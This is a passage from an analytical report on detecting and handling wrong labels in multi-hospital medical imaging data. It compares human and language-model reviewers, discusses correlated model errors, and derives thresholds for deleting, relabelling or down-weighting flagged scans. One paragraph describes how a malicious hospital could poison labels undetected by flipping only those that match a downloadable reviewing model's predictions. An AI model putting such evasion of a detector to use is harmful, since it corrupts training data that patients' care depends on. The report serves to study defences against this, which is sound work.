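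*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) is closer to the hospitals' problem, because its reviewers had to recognise bad annotations. Three people examined 127 questions that a vision-language model had got wrong, and decided whether the model had made a real mistake or the annotation was wrong. GPT-5.4 agreed with their majority on 88.2% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 on 84.3%. But the people marked the annotation as wrong in only 20 cases, so a reviewer that never did so would also have agreed with them on 84.3%. GPT-5.4 marked the annotation as wrong for only 2.6% of questions and Claude for 10.5%, compared with 15.7% for the people.

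A second check is more precise when it is run only on labels that a first detector has flagged. Suppose a reviewer missed 0.5% of wrong labels and rejected 8.5% of right ones, as GPT-5 mini did with answers. If it checked all 1,000 scans, it would reject about 50 wrong labels and 81 right ones, a precision of 38%. If it checked only the detector's 60 flags, it would reject about 35 wrong labels and 2 right ones, a precision of 94%.

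#### Shared mistakes

The 94% figure depends on the assumption that the reviewer finds the 25 false flags no harder to judge than other scans, but the detector flagged them because they look wrong. If the reviewer also rejected 15 of those 25, precision would be only 70%.

Models tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models and for models that shared a developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge, and combining them helped little. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Some of these apparent errors may come from conventions that the human raters never wrote down, and labels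 from ten hospitals could have the same problem.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the judgements of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, nearly as high as the 0.85 between GPT-4o and people. That could mean that both models are usually right, or that they share mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for contradictions that would reveal a shared error. A consistent shared error produces no contradictions, and it also invalidates limits on the error rate that are based on agreement.

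Disagreement between models doesn't prove that a label is wrong either. *iWorld-Bench* (2026) used three vision-language models from different developers to check 330,000 video annotations. It accepted the annotations on which all three agreed and sent the other 61,380 to human reviewers. In the end, 98.8% of all the annotations needed no change, which leaves about 4,000 corrections, so only around 6% of the disputed annotations were wrong. Automatically deleting every disputed clip would have discarded some 57,000 good annotations. The paper doesn't report how many of the annotations accepted unanimously were wrong.

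A reviewing model that isn't trained on the sealed labels has an advantage over any detector that is, because the seventh hospital can't corrupt it through those labels. But the hospital can download the same model, run it on its own scans and flip a label only when the flipped label matches the model's prediction.

### Choosing what to do with a flag

How much confirmation a flag needs depends on what the code will do with it. Suppose a correct label improves the model by v, a wrong one harms it by h, and the effects simply add up. If a flag is right with probability P, deleting the scan is better than leaving it alone when

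P > v ÷ (v + h)

One more correct label adds little among the 700 scans without a bleed. If v is a quarter of h for those scans, deletion helps once P exceeds 20%, and P is 58% for the hospitals' flags. If a correct epidural label is worth four times the harm of a wrong one, P has to exceed 80% before deletion helps.

Relabelling needs more. With a as the probability that the suggested label is correct when the old one is wrong, it beats deletion when

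P × a > h ÷ (v + h)

At the audit's median a of 73%, and with v equal to h, relabelling is the better choice only if P exceeds 68%. If v is a quarter of h, relabelling is never the better choice, because 27% of the new labels are wrong even when every flag is right. Of the checks above, only a verified sample large enough to contain many errors can measure a.

Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, relabel examples instead of discarding them. They show a language model a set of labelled examples that includes the one being checked, then have it label that one again. If the model gives a different label, even though it could have copied the one shown, the new label replaces the old one. They designed this method for emotions and moral judgements, where people often disagree and several labels may be defensible. They also had people evaluate the corrections, which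 nobody could do for the sealed scans.

Retraining without a batch of flagged scans can justify deleting them, provided that the test labels are trustworthy, but it can't justify relabelling them, because it only tests deletion. Conformal selection with a target false discovery rate of 20% gives a precision of at least 80% on average, but only across all the flags together. To get the same guarantee for the 100 epidural scans alone, the code would need verified epidural labels. With ten of those labels, it would have to flag at least 46 of the 100 scans or none.

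Down-weighting suits flags with little confirmation. The hospitals don't know P, and an intermediate weight limits the loss if they guess wrong. If they did know P, the calculation above would always favour full weight or none. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, FedSO's trust weights did better than either dropping or replacing labels. Leaving a label alone needs no confirmation. The approved code can apply different rules to different classes, for example deleting flagged "no bleed" scans, down-weighting flagged subdural ones and leaving every epidural label unchanged.
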